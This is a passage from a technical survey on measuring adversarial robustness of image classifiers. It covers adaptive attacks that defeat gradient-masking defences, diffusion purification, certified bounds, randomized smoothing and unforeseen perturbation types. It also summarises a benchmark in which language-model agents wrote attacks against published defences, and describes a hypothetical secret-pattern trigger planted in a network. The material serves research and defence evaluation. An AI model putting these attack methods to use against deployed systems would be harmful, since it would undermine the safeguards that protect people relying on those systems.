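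Measured robust accuracy can be high even when the true value is zero. Suppose someone takes a robust CIFAR-10 network and adds a detector that makes it give a wrong answer whenever a secret pattern is present. The pattern raises some pixel values by 8/255 and lowers the rest by the same amount. Every picture now has an adversarial example within the budget, so true robust accuracy is zero. If the detector has a sharp threshold, it gives no gradient until the pattern is nearly complete, and a random search would have to find one pattern among 2^3072. The network behaves as before on everything else, so all the checks above would give normal results, although anyone who read the model's code would find the detector immediately.

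## Attacks designed for one model, and proofs where attacks cannot settle the matter

An evaluator who reads the code of the network with the secret pattern can break it without any search by adding the pattern to every picture. An attack like this, designed for one model using knowledge of how it works, is called an adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks can find adversarial examples that standard attacks miss, but only a proof can show that no attack within the budget will succeed.

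### Planning an adaptive attack

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) read each defence's paper and code, guessed which component was stopping ordinary attacks, and tried the simplest attack that might get around it. If that failed, they used the failure to form a better guess. Their final attacks were always simpler than the ones the defenders had tried, and most were ordinary gradient searches with a well-chosen loss.

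Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the picture. Values of 108 and 109 both become 96, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixel. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) solves this by computing the output with the real rounding but computing the gradient as if rounding changed nothing. If the network would respond to a higher value, the attack now raises the pixel from 108 to 116, which rounds to 128. More generally, BPDA can compute the gradient using any smooth function that approximates the component blocking it.

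If a model has random components, the evaluator averages the gradient over many random draws, as described in the previous section. This is usually called expectation over transformation (EOT). The evaluator can also remove a component that hinders the attack, attack the simpler copy, and try the resulting pictures on the intact model. Only the result on the intact model counts, because a picture that fools the copy may not fool the original.

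The loss needs as much care as the gradient. Suppose a defence includes a detector that rejects suspicious pictures. Let a be the wrong class's lead over the correct one, and b the margin by which the picture escapes the detector. The attack succeeds only if both are positive. The sum a + b ranks a picture with a = 10 and b = −2, which the detector rejects, above one with a = 1 and b = 1, which succeeds. Maximising the smaller of a and b instead ranks the two correctly. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and they found that many evaluations had used inconsistent losses, with which even a perfect search can fail.

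They also evaded several detectors by choosing a clean image from another class and altering the attacked image until its values at an inner layer matched the clean image's. A detector that relies on those values then has little information to tell the two images apart.

### Two rounds of broken defences

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined the defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, recalls that the vast majority only made adversarial examples harder for standard attacks to find, without making models more robust, and that slightly modified attacks found them. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, counts seven broken defences.

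Researchers responded by running adaptive tests on their own defences. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences that came with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences, ten of which had an adaptive test, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13. For most, accuracy under attack fell to that of a model without the defence. Several of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

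Many models that combined a weak defence with adversarial training were less robust than those that used adversarial training alone, probably because the defence also weakened the attack used in training. One of the 13 was the network by Xiao and colleagues whose scores appeared in the last two sections. Each of its layers keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can switch many values on or off. According to RobustBench, an adaptive attack left another network with the same defence only 0.16% robust accuracy, even though it had been adversarially trained.

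Carlini blames incentives as well as the difficulty of the work. Researchers who spend six months on a defence and then break it have nothing to publish. The top conferences were each receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences, too many for the few reviewers who knew how to check them.

### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

A defence from 2024 shows what each step of an adaptive attack can add. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan designed "Ensemble everything everywhere" to make a classifier robust without adversarial training. It has three parts:

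- It makes several copies of the picture at different resolutions and adds random noise to each.
- It attaches a small classifier to many layers of the network, so that each layer produces its own logits.
- It combines these logits with a rule called CrossMax, which limits how much any single layer can affect the result.

CrossMax shifts each layer's logits so that the layer's top class scores zero, and then shifts each class's scores so that its highest score across the layers is zero. The final score for a class is its third-highest across the layers. Suppose five layers give "cat" the shifted scores 0, −1, −2, −3 and −9. The final score is −2. An attack that raises the −3 to −2.5 and the −9 to −4 has made progress, but the final score is still −2, so the gradient doesn't reflect that progress. A plain average would rise from −3 to −1.9.

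The designers reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their best version without adversarial training. They also showed that unlimited attacks towards a class such as "cat" produced pictures with visible cat features. Robust models often behave this way, so the result seemed to be evidence that the gradients were sound.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), a different team from those behind TRADES and the provably robust networks, tested models that they trained with the released code in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. In a test with planted adversarial examples, the designers' original attack found only 60% of them, and passing requires 95%. A plot of the loss had many spikes, most of which disappeared when the team held the random choices fixed.

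They then built up an attack in stages, all with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + built on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more draws, more steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
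| Best of this attack and a version of APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD worked better than AutoAttack here, probably because 500 steps let some of the randomness average out. The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, 21.4 points, came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while building the adversarial examples, then testing them on the full defence. This shows that CrossMax had kept attacks from finding adversarial examples that fool the full defence. The last stage of the PGD attack used up to 100 random draws per gradient. In a separate test with APGD, more draws helped up to about 100, but not consistently beyond that.

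The evaluation used only 100 images from each dataset, so the 10.9% accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about six points. Sampling error that small can't explain a drop from 62% to 11%. The model had seemed to combine nearly 89% clean accuracy with 62% robust accuracy without adversarial training, but most of that apparent robustness was due to inadequate testing.

An earlier version of the evaluation wrongly reported robust accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to the attack's code. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round limited changes to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. Fort measured total changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. After 16 rounds the limit would have reached 128/255, enough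 to turn any picture grey. Zhang and colleagues corrected the code, and the table shows results from the new version. They now save the finished adversarial pictures to disk and evaluate them with a separate program against the original defence and data, which is a good precaution for any attack.

Fort says the defence keeps some robustness. His own attack, kept within the proper perturbation budget, left the defence with more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. He tested a stronger version of the defence than Zhang and colleagues did and calls the figure preliminary, so the two results don't contradict each other. He also showed an audience two successfully attacked pictures with a short list of possible classes, and most people chose the same wrong class as the model. If an attack changes what a picture shows, the model's answer is hardly a mistake, but two pictures are too few to show how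 often this happens.

### Diffusion purification

Purification cleans a picture before an ordinary classifier sees it. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds noise to the picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise over many steps, with the aim of removing the attacker's changes too. The classifier needs no adversarial training. The full gradient is hard to compute because the calculation runs back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory.

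Early evaluations of diffusion purification approximated its gradients. The simplest approximation is BPDA with the assumption that purification leaves the picture unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works against simple filters but not against diffusion, because diffusion purifiers make substantial, structured changes even to clean pictures, so the assumed gradient has little to do with the real one. The DiffPure team ran AutoAttack with a better approximation, the adjoint method. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether even this was the best way to compute full gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) divided the calculation into segments to save memory and added a loss at the intermediate denoising steps. It beat earlier adaptive attacks on diffusion purification by a large margin.

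*ADBM* (2024) found that the improved tests were still too weak. One did not compute the full gradient, and another used too few steps or random draws. The paper's own test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, at 8/255, covered six settings of the noising stage. Clean accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 92.4% and robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0%. Every setting with higher clean accuracy had lower robust accuracy, so purification also involves a trade-off between the two.

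The next table puts these figures beside others. The tests used different versions of diffusion purification, so small differences mean little.

| Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack for random models, as cited in 2026 | 71.29% |
| PGD with full gradients and EOT | 46.84% |
| ADBM's test, six settings | 42.2% to 49.0% |
| Attack with the randomness controlled | 16.8% |
| DiffBreak's low-frequency attack | 0.0% |

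The second and fourth figures come from earlier studies that *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) summarises. Unlike the rows above it, the 16.8% measures robustness when the randomness is controlled, so that the attacker knows which noise the purifier will draw. An outside attacker normally wouldn't know this, so 16.8% may be too pessimistic for a deployed system. But it suggests that much of the measured robustness comes from unpredictability rather than from removing the attacker's changes.

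DiffBreak, by Kassis and colleagues, spreads smooth changes across the picture and keeps it visually similar to the original, but does not obey the ℓ∞ limit, so its 0.0% result is not comparable with the other rows. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues also found errors in how earlier tests computed gradients, and that purifiers failed even with a majority vote over several random runs.

Papers on new purifiers continue to report high scores. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% robust accuracy for a version of DiffPure and 90.10% for its own method under the same DiffBreak attack. The new method therefore resists an attack that broke older ones, but most of the 13 defences tested in 2020 could also claim to resist attacks that broke earlier methods.

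The same question applies to a September 2026 defence that does not use purification. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* builds a network from units that behave like coupled oscillators with random starting states. It reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, which is higher than any model on the RobustBench leaderboard. Its evaluation included black-box attacks, transfer attacks and the version of AutoAttack for random models. The AutoAttack tests used 20 draws per gradient, but the PGD tests used only five. The same version of AutoAttack once gave DiffPure 71.29%, so the 76.63% needs confirmation. An evaluator could check it by fixing the starting states, running a long attack on the resulting non-random network, and testing the attacked images on the random one.

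### Additions to adversarially trained networks

MeanSparse, which had the highest AutoAttack score in VanillaBench, no longer leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking. It replaces an internal value with its channel's average when the two are close. Suppose the average is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.10. Every value from 0.40 to 0.60 then becomes 0.50, so the gradient is zero across that range, as it was with rounded pixels. At 0.55, the true gradient therefore gives an attack no information about the sudden change in output that would come from moving the value to 0.61.

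BPDA treats the operation as if it changed nothing. With this substitution, APGD lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, just below the 73.71% of the network it modifies. RobustBench lists similar results for two other MeanSparse models, one of them on its CIFAR-100 leaderboard, and for a network with an added block based on differential equations:

| Addition | Original network, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
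|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the addition seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but the gain disappeared under an attack that accounted for the addition. For the differential-equation block, the evaluators built adversarial examples on the original network and tried them on the modified one. These results remove the evidence that the additions help. They do not prove that the additions do harm, because every figure is an upper bound and the original networks may also be less robust than listed. The leaderboard does not list who ran the MeanSparse tests, so they may not have been independent.

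Designers sometimes run a good adaptive test themselves. MixedNUTS tests its combination of a standard-trained and a robust model, described earlier, with a version of AutoAttack adapted to that method. The adapted attack lowered robust accuracy only from 70.08% to 69.71%. The combined model's clean accuracy is 95.19%, 1.5 points higher than that of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, but its robust accuracy is about four points lower.

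Plain adversarial training has a much better record than any of these additions. In 2020, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from a published 47.04% to 44.04%, which RobustBench still lists as the best known figure. When the original teams added a stronger targeted attack to AutoAttack for 11 later adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the scores fell by at most 0.13 points. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack called MALT lowered the scores of two such networks by 0.01 and 0.06 points. Zhang and colleagues even write that every other type of defence without a proof has been broken.

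Adversarially trained networks usually contain nothing that blocks gradients, which helps explain why their scores hold up. RobustBench's maintainers argue on these grounds that a fixed test is accurate enough for most models, provided the rules exclude models that interfere with attacks. They also point out that adaptive tests take a lot of time and can't be standardised. The argument is convincing for plain adversarial training with many attack steps. It doesn't cover the faulty TRADES runs or the collapsed single-step networks, which also had no special components, although AutoAttack did expose them.

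For most entries on the leaderboard, the best known robust accuracy equals the AutoAttack score, which may mean that nobody has tried any other attack. The absence of a lower figure is therefore weaker evidence that the score is accurate when a model contains an unusual component.

### Whether AI agents can do this work

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this with language-model agents that could read files and write and run code. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and got 51 implementations to run. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

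For each defence, an agent had to produce altered versions of 1,000 pictures within the budget. The attack counted as a success if it brought accuracy below half of the clean accuracy. The best agent on the real defences used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked in four stages:

| Stage | Real defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Get the defended model to classify a picture | 31 |
| Make it produce usable gradients | 22 |
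| Attack it with a single step | 13 |
| Attack it with many steps | 11 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the course exercises, breaking 18 of 24, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13. Scores on tidy exercises therefore predicted performance on real research code poorly. No agent broke any of the 16 defences that used an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked.

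The last two stages are the closest to what an expert evaluator does. In one case, the agent wrote a substitute for a component that had no gradient, but the substitute just summed the pixel values. It ran without errors but gave the attack no useful information. When gradients existed but were misleading, the agent never found a remedy. Giving agents the defence's paper did not help, and even an earlier paper explaining how to break the defence made no significant difference.

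These results date from March 2025. Difficulty working with unfamiliar code stopped 20 of the 51 attempts at the first stage, but language models have since become much better at this, so current agents could probably break many more defences. The attempts already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. The task also suits automation because a program can check the result by measuring how much each picture was changed and running it through the defence.

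The success criterion is better for comparing agents than for judging defences. The network from *Adversarial Training for Free!* has 86.11% clean and 41.47% robust accuracy, so a standard attack would count as breaking it, even though the network is about as robust as its AutoAttack score indicates. An agent's failure is also no evidence that a defence is robust, especially if the agent never got the model to run.

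### Interval bounds

Gradient masking cannot invalidate a correct proof of robustness, because the proof does not rely on a search for adversarial examples. Such a proof would not certify any picture for the network with the secret pattern, since every picture has an adversarial example on that network.

The simplest proof method, interval bound propagation, replaces each value in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. Each input starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε. For a layer that computes Wx + b, the centre c and the half-width r of the ranges change as follows:

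$$c' = Wc+b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

Here |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. Most networks then replace negative values with zero, so the method does the same to both ends of each range. At the last layer, the method calculates the smallest possible lead of the correct class over each other class. If every lead is positive, no change within the budget can alter the answer.

An example network has two inputs, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.2$. Its hidden values are $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$, with negative results replaced by zero. The correct class leads by $h_1 - h_2 + 0.2$.

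| Value | No attack | Range at ε = 0.05 | Range at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| $x_2$ | 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| $h_1$ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| $h_2$ | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Lead | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

At a budget of 0.05, the lead is always at least 0.1, so the method certifies the input. At 0.1, the range includes negative values and the proof fails. But the network is robust at that budget too, because within these ranges $h_1 - h_2 + 0.2$ simplifies to $0.7 - 2x_2$, which never falls below 0.1. The interval method misses this because it combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$. The lowest $h_1$ occurs only when $x_1$ is 0.5 and the highest $h_2$ only when $x_1$ is 0.7, so no single input can produce both.

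Such errors build up from layer to layer, so interval bounds on an ordinary deep network are usually too wide to prove anything. Other methods track how the values depend on each other, which gives tighter bounds but takes longer. Researchers can also train the network to be easier to verify. They compute the loss from the worst logits the ranges allow, giving the correct class its lowest possible value and every other class its highest. The network then learns weights that keep the ranges narrow, but these weights also limit what it can compute, which lowers clean accuracy.

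RobustBench lists one such network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, by the team of Zhang and Chen whose MNIST results appeared in the first section. This table compares it with two adversarially trained networks and a standard-trained one:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for proofs | 44.73% | 32.24% | 32.64% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | none listed | 44.04% |
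| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | none listed | 73.71% |
| Standard-trained | 94.78% | none listed | 0.0% |

The proof and the attack leave only 40 of the 10,000 test pictures undecided for the first network, so its robust accuracy is known almost exactly, but its clean accuracy is 50 points lower than the standard-trained network's. Bartoldson and colleagues' network could in principle have a robust accuracy anywhere from zero to 73.71%, although a figure near the top of that range is much more likely, judging by the record of adversarial training.

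For most uses, this certainty isn't worth the lost accuracy. Suppose, in the earlier cost formula, that one input in 100 is attacked and an error on an attacked input counts 100 times as much as an ordinary error. The network trained for proofs then has an expected cost of about 1,225 per 1,000 inputs. Bartoldson and colleagues' network would have an expected cost of about 1,063 even if every attack on it succeeded. The network trained for proofs would have the lower expected cost only if every attack on their network succeeded and each success counted more than about 150 times as much as an ordinary error.

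### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues, gives proofs for networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box. It turns an existing classifier into a new one that votes:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add fresh random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy with the original network.
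3. Give the most common class as the answer.
4. Use the vote to calculate a value p that the true probability of the winning class exceeds with high confidence, such as 99.9%.

If p is above one half, the answer cannot change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

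The formula comes from asking how much an attacker could possibly change the vote. Moving the picture by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and most of the old and new clouds overlap if d is small compared with σ. In the worst case, all the copies that give the winning class lie on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker pushes the cloud straight across it. The winning share then falls from p to

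$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma\big)$$

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28. For any network, a change of length 0.2 lowers the winning share to 68% at worst, and a change of length 0.32 lowers it to one half at worst.

Certifying the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 with the same noise requires p to be at least 97.7%. The number of copies also limits the result, because a small vote cannot establish a probability close to one. Even if every copy agrees, at 99.9% confidence:

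| Noisy copies | Highest provable p | Largest certified length, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 |

A system that uses this proof must run the network on hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of each picture. More noise extends the certified length but hides more of the picture, which lowers clean accuracy. A diffusion model can help by removing noise from each copy before classification. Here the guarantee depends only on the vote among the copies, so it holds even if the diffusion model's gradients are misleading.

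Smoothing is poorly suited to the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows changes to a CIFAR-10 picture with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. With σ = 0.25, proving safety at that length would take about four trillion noisy copies, even if the network gave them all the same label. With σ = 1, the network would only need to classify 96% of copies correctly, but the noise would be as large as the full range of pixel values, leaving little of a small picture visible.

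Proofs can also fail because of errors in the software that computes them. Talluri reports that SoundnessBench, a benchmark by He and colleagues, revealed bugs in three established verifiers. Running a strong attack on the certified pictures is a useful check because a single success within the certified budget would mean there is an error in the proof, its code or the attack.

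## Testing whether the perturbation limit matches real threats

Even if a proof showed that a CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy was exactly 70% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, that figure would cover only those changes. Attackers can make larger changes or changes of another kind, which makes the score too optimistic. Some changes within the limit also alter what a picture shows, and the score is too pessimistic when it counts the model's answers to those pictures as errors.

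### Larger budgets and other norms

Robust accuracy can only fall as the perturbation budget grows, and it often falls fast. Hou and Liu trained an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network at 4/255 and attacked it with twenty steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 65.5% against attacks at 4/255 and 36.6% at 8/255. A network trained at 8/255 fell from 65.7% to 43.1% between the same two budgets, so most of the first network's drop came from the stronger attack and only about six points from training at too small a budget. On CIFAR-100, the network trained at 4/255 fell from 34.3% to 15.9%.

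An exact ℓ∞ score also gives only a weak guarantee for other norms. For a picture with n values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

Every change with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.031 lies within the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is sixteen times as large. Proven robustness at that ℓ2 budget covers ℓ∞ changes of only up to about 2.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture. A model needs separate tests for changes beyond these limits, and it can do poorly on them, as Gowal and colleagues' network did under ℓ1.

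Changing the budget can also change how models rank. Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget and found that 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. At a budget above the usual 0.5, a model trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together swapped places with one trained only against ℓ∞.

### Unforeseen kinds of change

Norms are a poor guide to how different two pictures look. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change a pixel value at a sharp edge from 20 to 220. That change is 25 times the usual ℓ∞ budget, though the picture looks the same.

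Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how far training against norm-bounded changes protects a model from other kinds. They adversarially trained 50-layer networks on 100 of the ImageNet classes and tested them against six attacks not used in training. One attack was bounded by the ℓ1 norm. The others warped the picture smoothly, altered its JPEG-compressed form, or covered parts of it with fog, snow or striped noise. Each attack searched for the most damaging change it could make, for example by adjusting the direction and brightness of the snowflakes.

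The team scored each model against each attack at six sizes:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{sum of the model's accuracies}}{\text{sum of the best accuracies from training against that attack}}$$

A score of 100 means the model does as well as networks trained specifically for that attack. The last column of the table averages the scores for the six unforeseen attacks. The ℓ2 budget is for pixel values from 0 to 1.

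| Training attack | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255, and ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Training at 4/255 tripled the score on unforeseen attacks and lowered clean accuracy by only 2.8 points, so some protection carries over. Raising the budget to 32/255 improved the ℓ∞ score by another 16 points but made the model worse against everything else, a loss that would not show up in ℓ∞ tests alone.

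Even the best score against unforeseen attacks, about 51, is far below the scores from training against a known attack, which are all above 80. The accuracies behind these scores are probably too high, because each attack pushed the picture towards a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than reaching the closest one.

Some methods without adversarial training also helped a little. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised the unforeseen score of a network trained on all of ImageNet from 13.2 to 23.2. This is much less protection than adversarial training gives, but clean accuracy on the 100 classes also rose, from 94.2% to 95.1%.

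In *OODRobustBench*, a later study of many more models, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran about 60,700 evaluations on 706 robust models, with 23 shifts in the type of picture and six unforeseen kinds of attack. (This is not the Li team that found gradient masking in TRADES.) Robustness dropped severely under these shifts. The 2024 conference version reports that a model's robustness under familiar conditions predicts its robustness under new ones and that, based on this relationship, existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness under the new conditions. A standard score is therefore useful for ranking models even when its absolute value is too optimistic. Li and colleagues also found that extra data, data augmentation, newer architectures and some forms of regularisation improve robustness to unforeseen attacks.

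Patches and physical objects are even further from the usual limits. An attacker who replaces a 5-by-5-pixel square in a CIFAR-10 image changes only 75 of its 3,072 values, but each can move across its whole range. The ℓ2 length of the change can therefore reach 8.7, about 17 times the usual limit. Robust accuracy measured under the usual ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit doesn't show whether a model can resist such a patch.

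Kang and colleagues cite attacks that use carefully placed patches on stop signs and altered spectacle frames against face-recognition systems. They left such attacks out of their own test because each needs a physical object and applies only to certain types of image. An evaluator who expects this threat has to test the actual system with printed patches or objects, at the distances and in the lighting expected in use.

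### MultiRobustBench

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all:

- Three attacks bounded by the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.
- ReColor, which changes colours in a similar way across neighbouring pixels.
- StAdv, which moves individual pixels by small distances, and an elastic attack, which warps the picture more smoothly.
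- Two attacks on the JPEG-compressed picture.
- An attack limited by LPIPS, a distance based on how differently a trained network responds to two pictures.

The team also trained small specialist networks, each against one attack at one strength. A model's competitiveness ratio for an attack is the model's accuracy as a percentage of the specialists' average accuracy. For example, if the specialists average 50% accuracy and the model gets 20%, the ratio is 40. One leaderboard ranks models by their average ratio over all the attacks, and another by their lowest ratio. The table shows the top three on each.

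| Leaderboard | Training | Clean accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, with extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Average | ℓ2 attacks, with a million synthetic pictures | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Lowest | LPIPS attacks, with a penalty on varying outputs | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Lowest | LPIPS attacks | 71.58% | 3.04 |
| Lowest | Random changes, with smoothness penalties | 72.14% | 2.47 |

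Every model therefore had at least one attack under which it kept less than 4% of the specialists' accuracy. Dai and colleagues describe this as worse than random guessing. A classifier that calls every picture a cat is right 10% of the time under any attack, so its lowest ratio would be at least 10%, three times the best model's. The comparison shows how badly the models failed, but also that a classifier can have a higher worst-case ratio and still be useless.

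The result is partly explained by the choice of attack strengths, which reached about 0.1 under ℓ∞ and 2.5 under ℓ2, roughly three and five times the usual budgets. The ratio accounts for the difficulty of each attack, since the specialists faced the same one, but each specialist had to resist only that attack at that strength. A poor worst-case ratio is therefore weaker evidence of how a model would handle mild attacks of an unfamiliar kind.

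Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest. The best average ratio any model achieved was 38.5 against elastic attacks and 50.4 against StAdv. Dai and colleagues also measured global warps, such as rotations, and overall shifts in hue, brightness and contrast. They left these out of the rankings because models withstand them much more easily than StAdv and ReColor.

Changes that help against one known attack did not always help here. In separate experiments with LPIPS training, networks with 18 or 34 layers generally had higher clean accuracy and higher ratios than networks with 50 or 101 layers. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst ratio, mainly because of elastic attacks. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average ratio to 69.14 and left the worst ratio about the same.

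Talluri reports a smaller gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading models tested under several norms. The gap depends heavily on which attacks and attack strengths the evaluator includes, so these figures are not comparable.

### Why broader protection costs more clean accuracy

Training against several kinds of perturbation usually means attacking each image with every kind and learning from the version with the highest loss. The network then has to stop relying on any feature that even one of the attacks can reverse.

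Extending the example by Tsipras and colleagues shows this. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the 10,000 weak features but not the strong one, which is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but spreading that budget over the weak features would move their average by only 0.0002. Against either attacker alone, some classifier keeps at least 95% accuracy.

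If the attacker can choose either method, an input with a strong feature of −1 and weak features typical of +1 could equally be a +1 whose strong feature the attacker flipped or a −1 whose weak features the attacker reversed. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 52.5%.

If the data also contains a feature of +3 or −3 whose sign matches the label 80% of the time, neither attacker can flip that sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has 80% accuracy with or without an attack. Training against both attackers therefore favours this classifier, although its clean accuracy is 15 points lower than that of a classifier trained only against the ℓ∞ attacker.

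Kang and colleagues found a smaller loss of clean accuracy on real pictures. Adding an ℓ2 attack to ℓ∞ training at 8/255 raised the ℓ2 score from 72.0 to 87.3 and lowered clean accuracy from 79.8% to 76.5%. But training on the ℓ2 attack alone gave almost the same results with half the computation, so most of the loss came from the ℓ2 attack itself. Other combinations did worse. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks together gave poorer results than ℓ1 training alone, and training against ℓ∞ and elastic attacks never matched the elastic score of a network trained on moderate elastic attacks.

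### Attacked pictures that no longer show their class

The usual limit can also be too generous to the attacker. To find out, people have to look at the attacked pictures.

Bartoldson and colleagues did this for their best CIFAR-10 model, which misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled all of these attacked pictures and recorded whether their confidence was high or low. GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled them too. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked pictures, and each scored at least 21% lower on these than on the clean versions, which they labelled afterwards.

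The team counted an attacked picture as valid if two of the four raters chose the correct class, or if one chose it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures. In 39% of these, most raters made the same wrong choice as the model, often because the attack had made the picture look like another object. In the rest, the original object was too unclear to recognise.

Excluding the invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to

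$$\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000-727}=79.49\%$$

There were only three raters, all from the team that built the model. The team has published some of the pictures as an online quiz so that others can add their answers.

Nobody rated the 7,371 attacked pictures that the model classified correctly. The team assumed that people would get all of them right, which gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the full attacked test set. The model's revised score also treats all of these pictures as valid, but this probably has little effect. If 200 of them were invalid, the score would be 7,171/9,073, or 79.0%.

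A third problem is that the 2,629 pictures include about 630 that the model gets wrong without any attack. Some of the invalid pictures may have been unclear from the start. Excluding those would correct for poor source pictures rather than for too large a perturbation budget.

The correction also applies only to this model, because AutoAttack produces different pictures for each network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. A robust network resists changes that people can't see, so an attack has to alter the visible content. Invalid pictures may therefore make up a growing share of the errors as models improve. For this model they account for just over a quarter, and the other 1,902 are pictures that, by the study's own test, people could still recognise.

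### Whether detectable attacks should count

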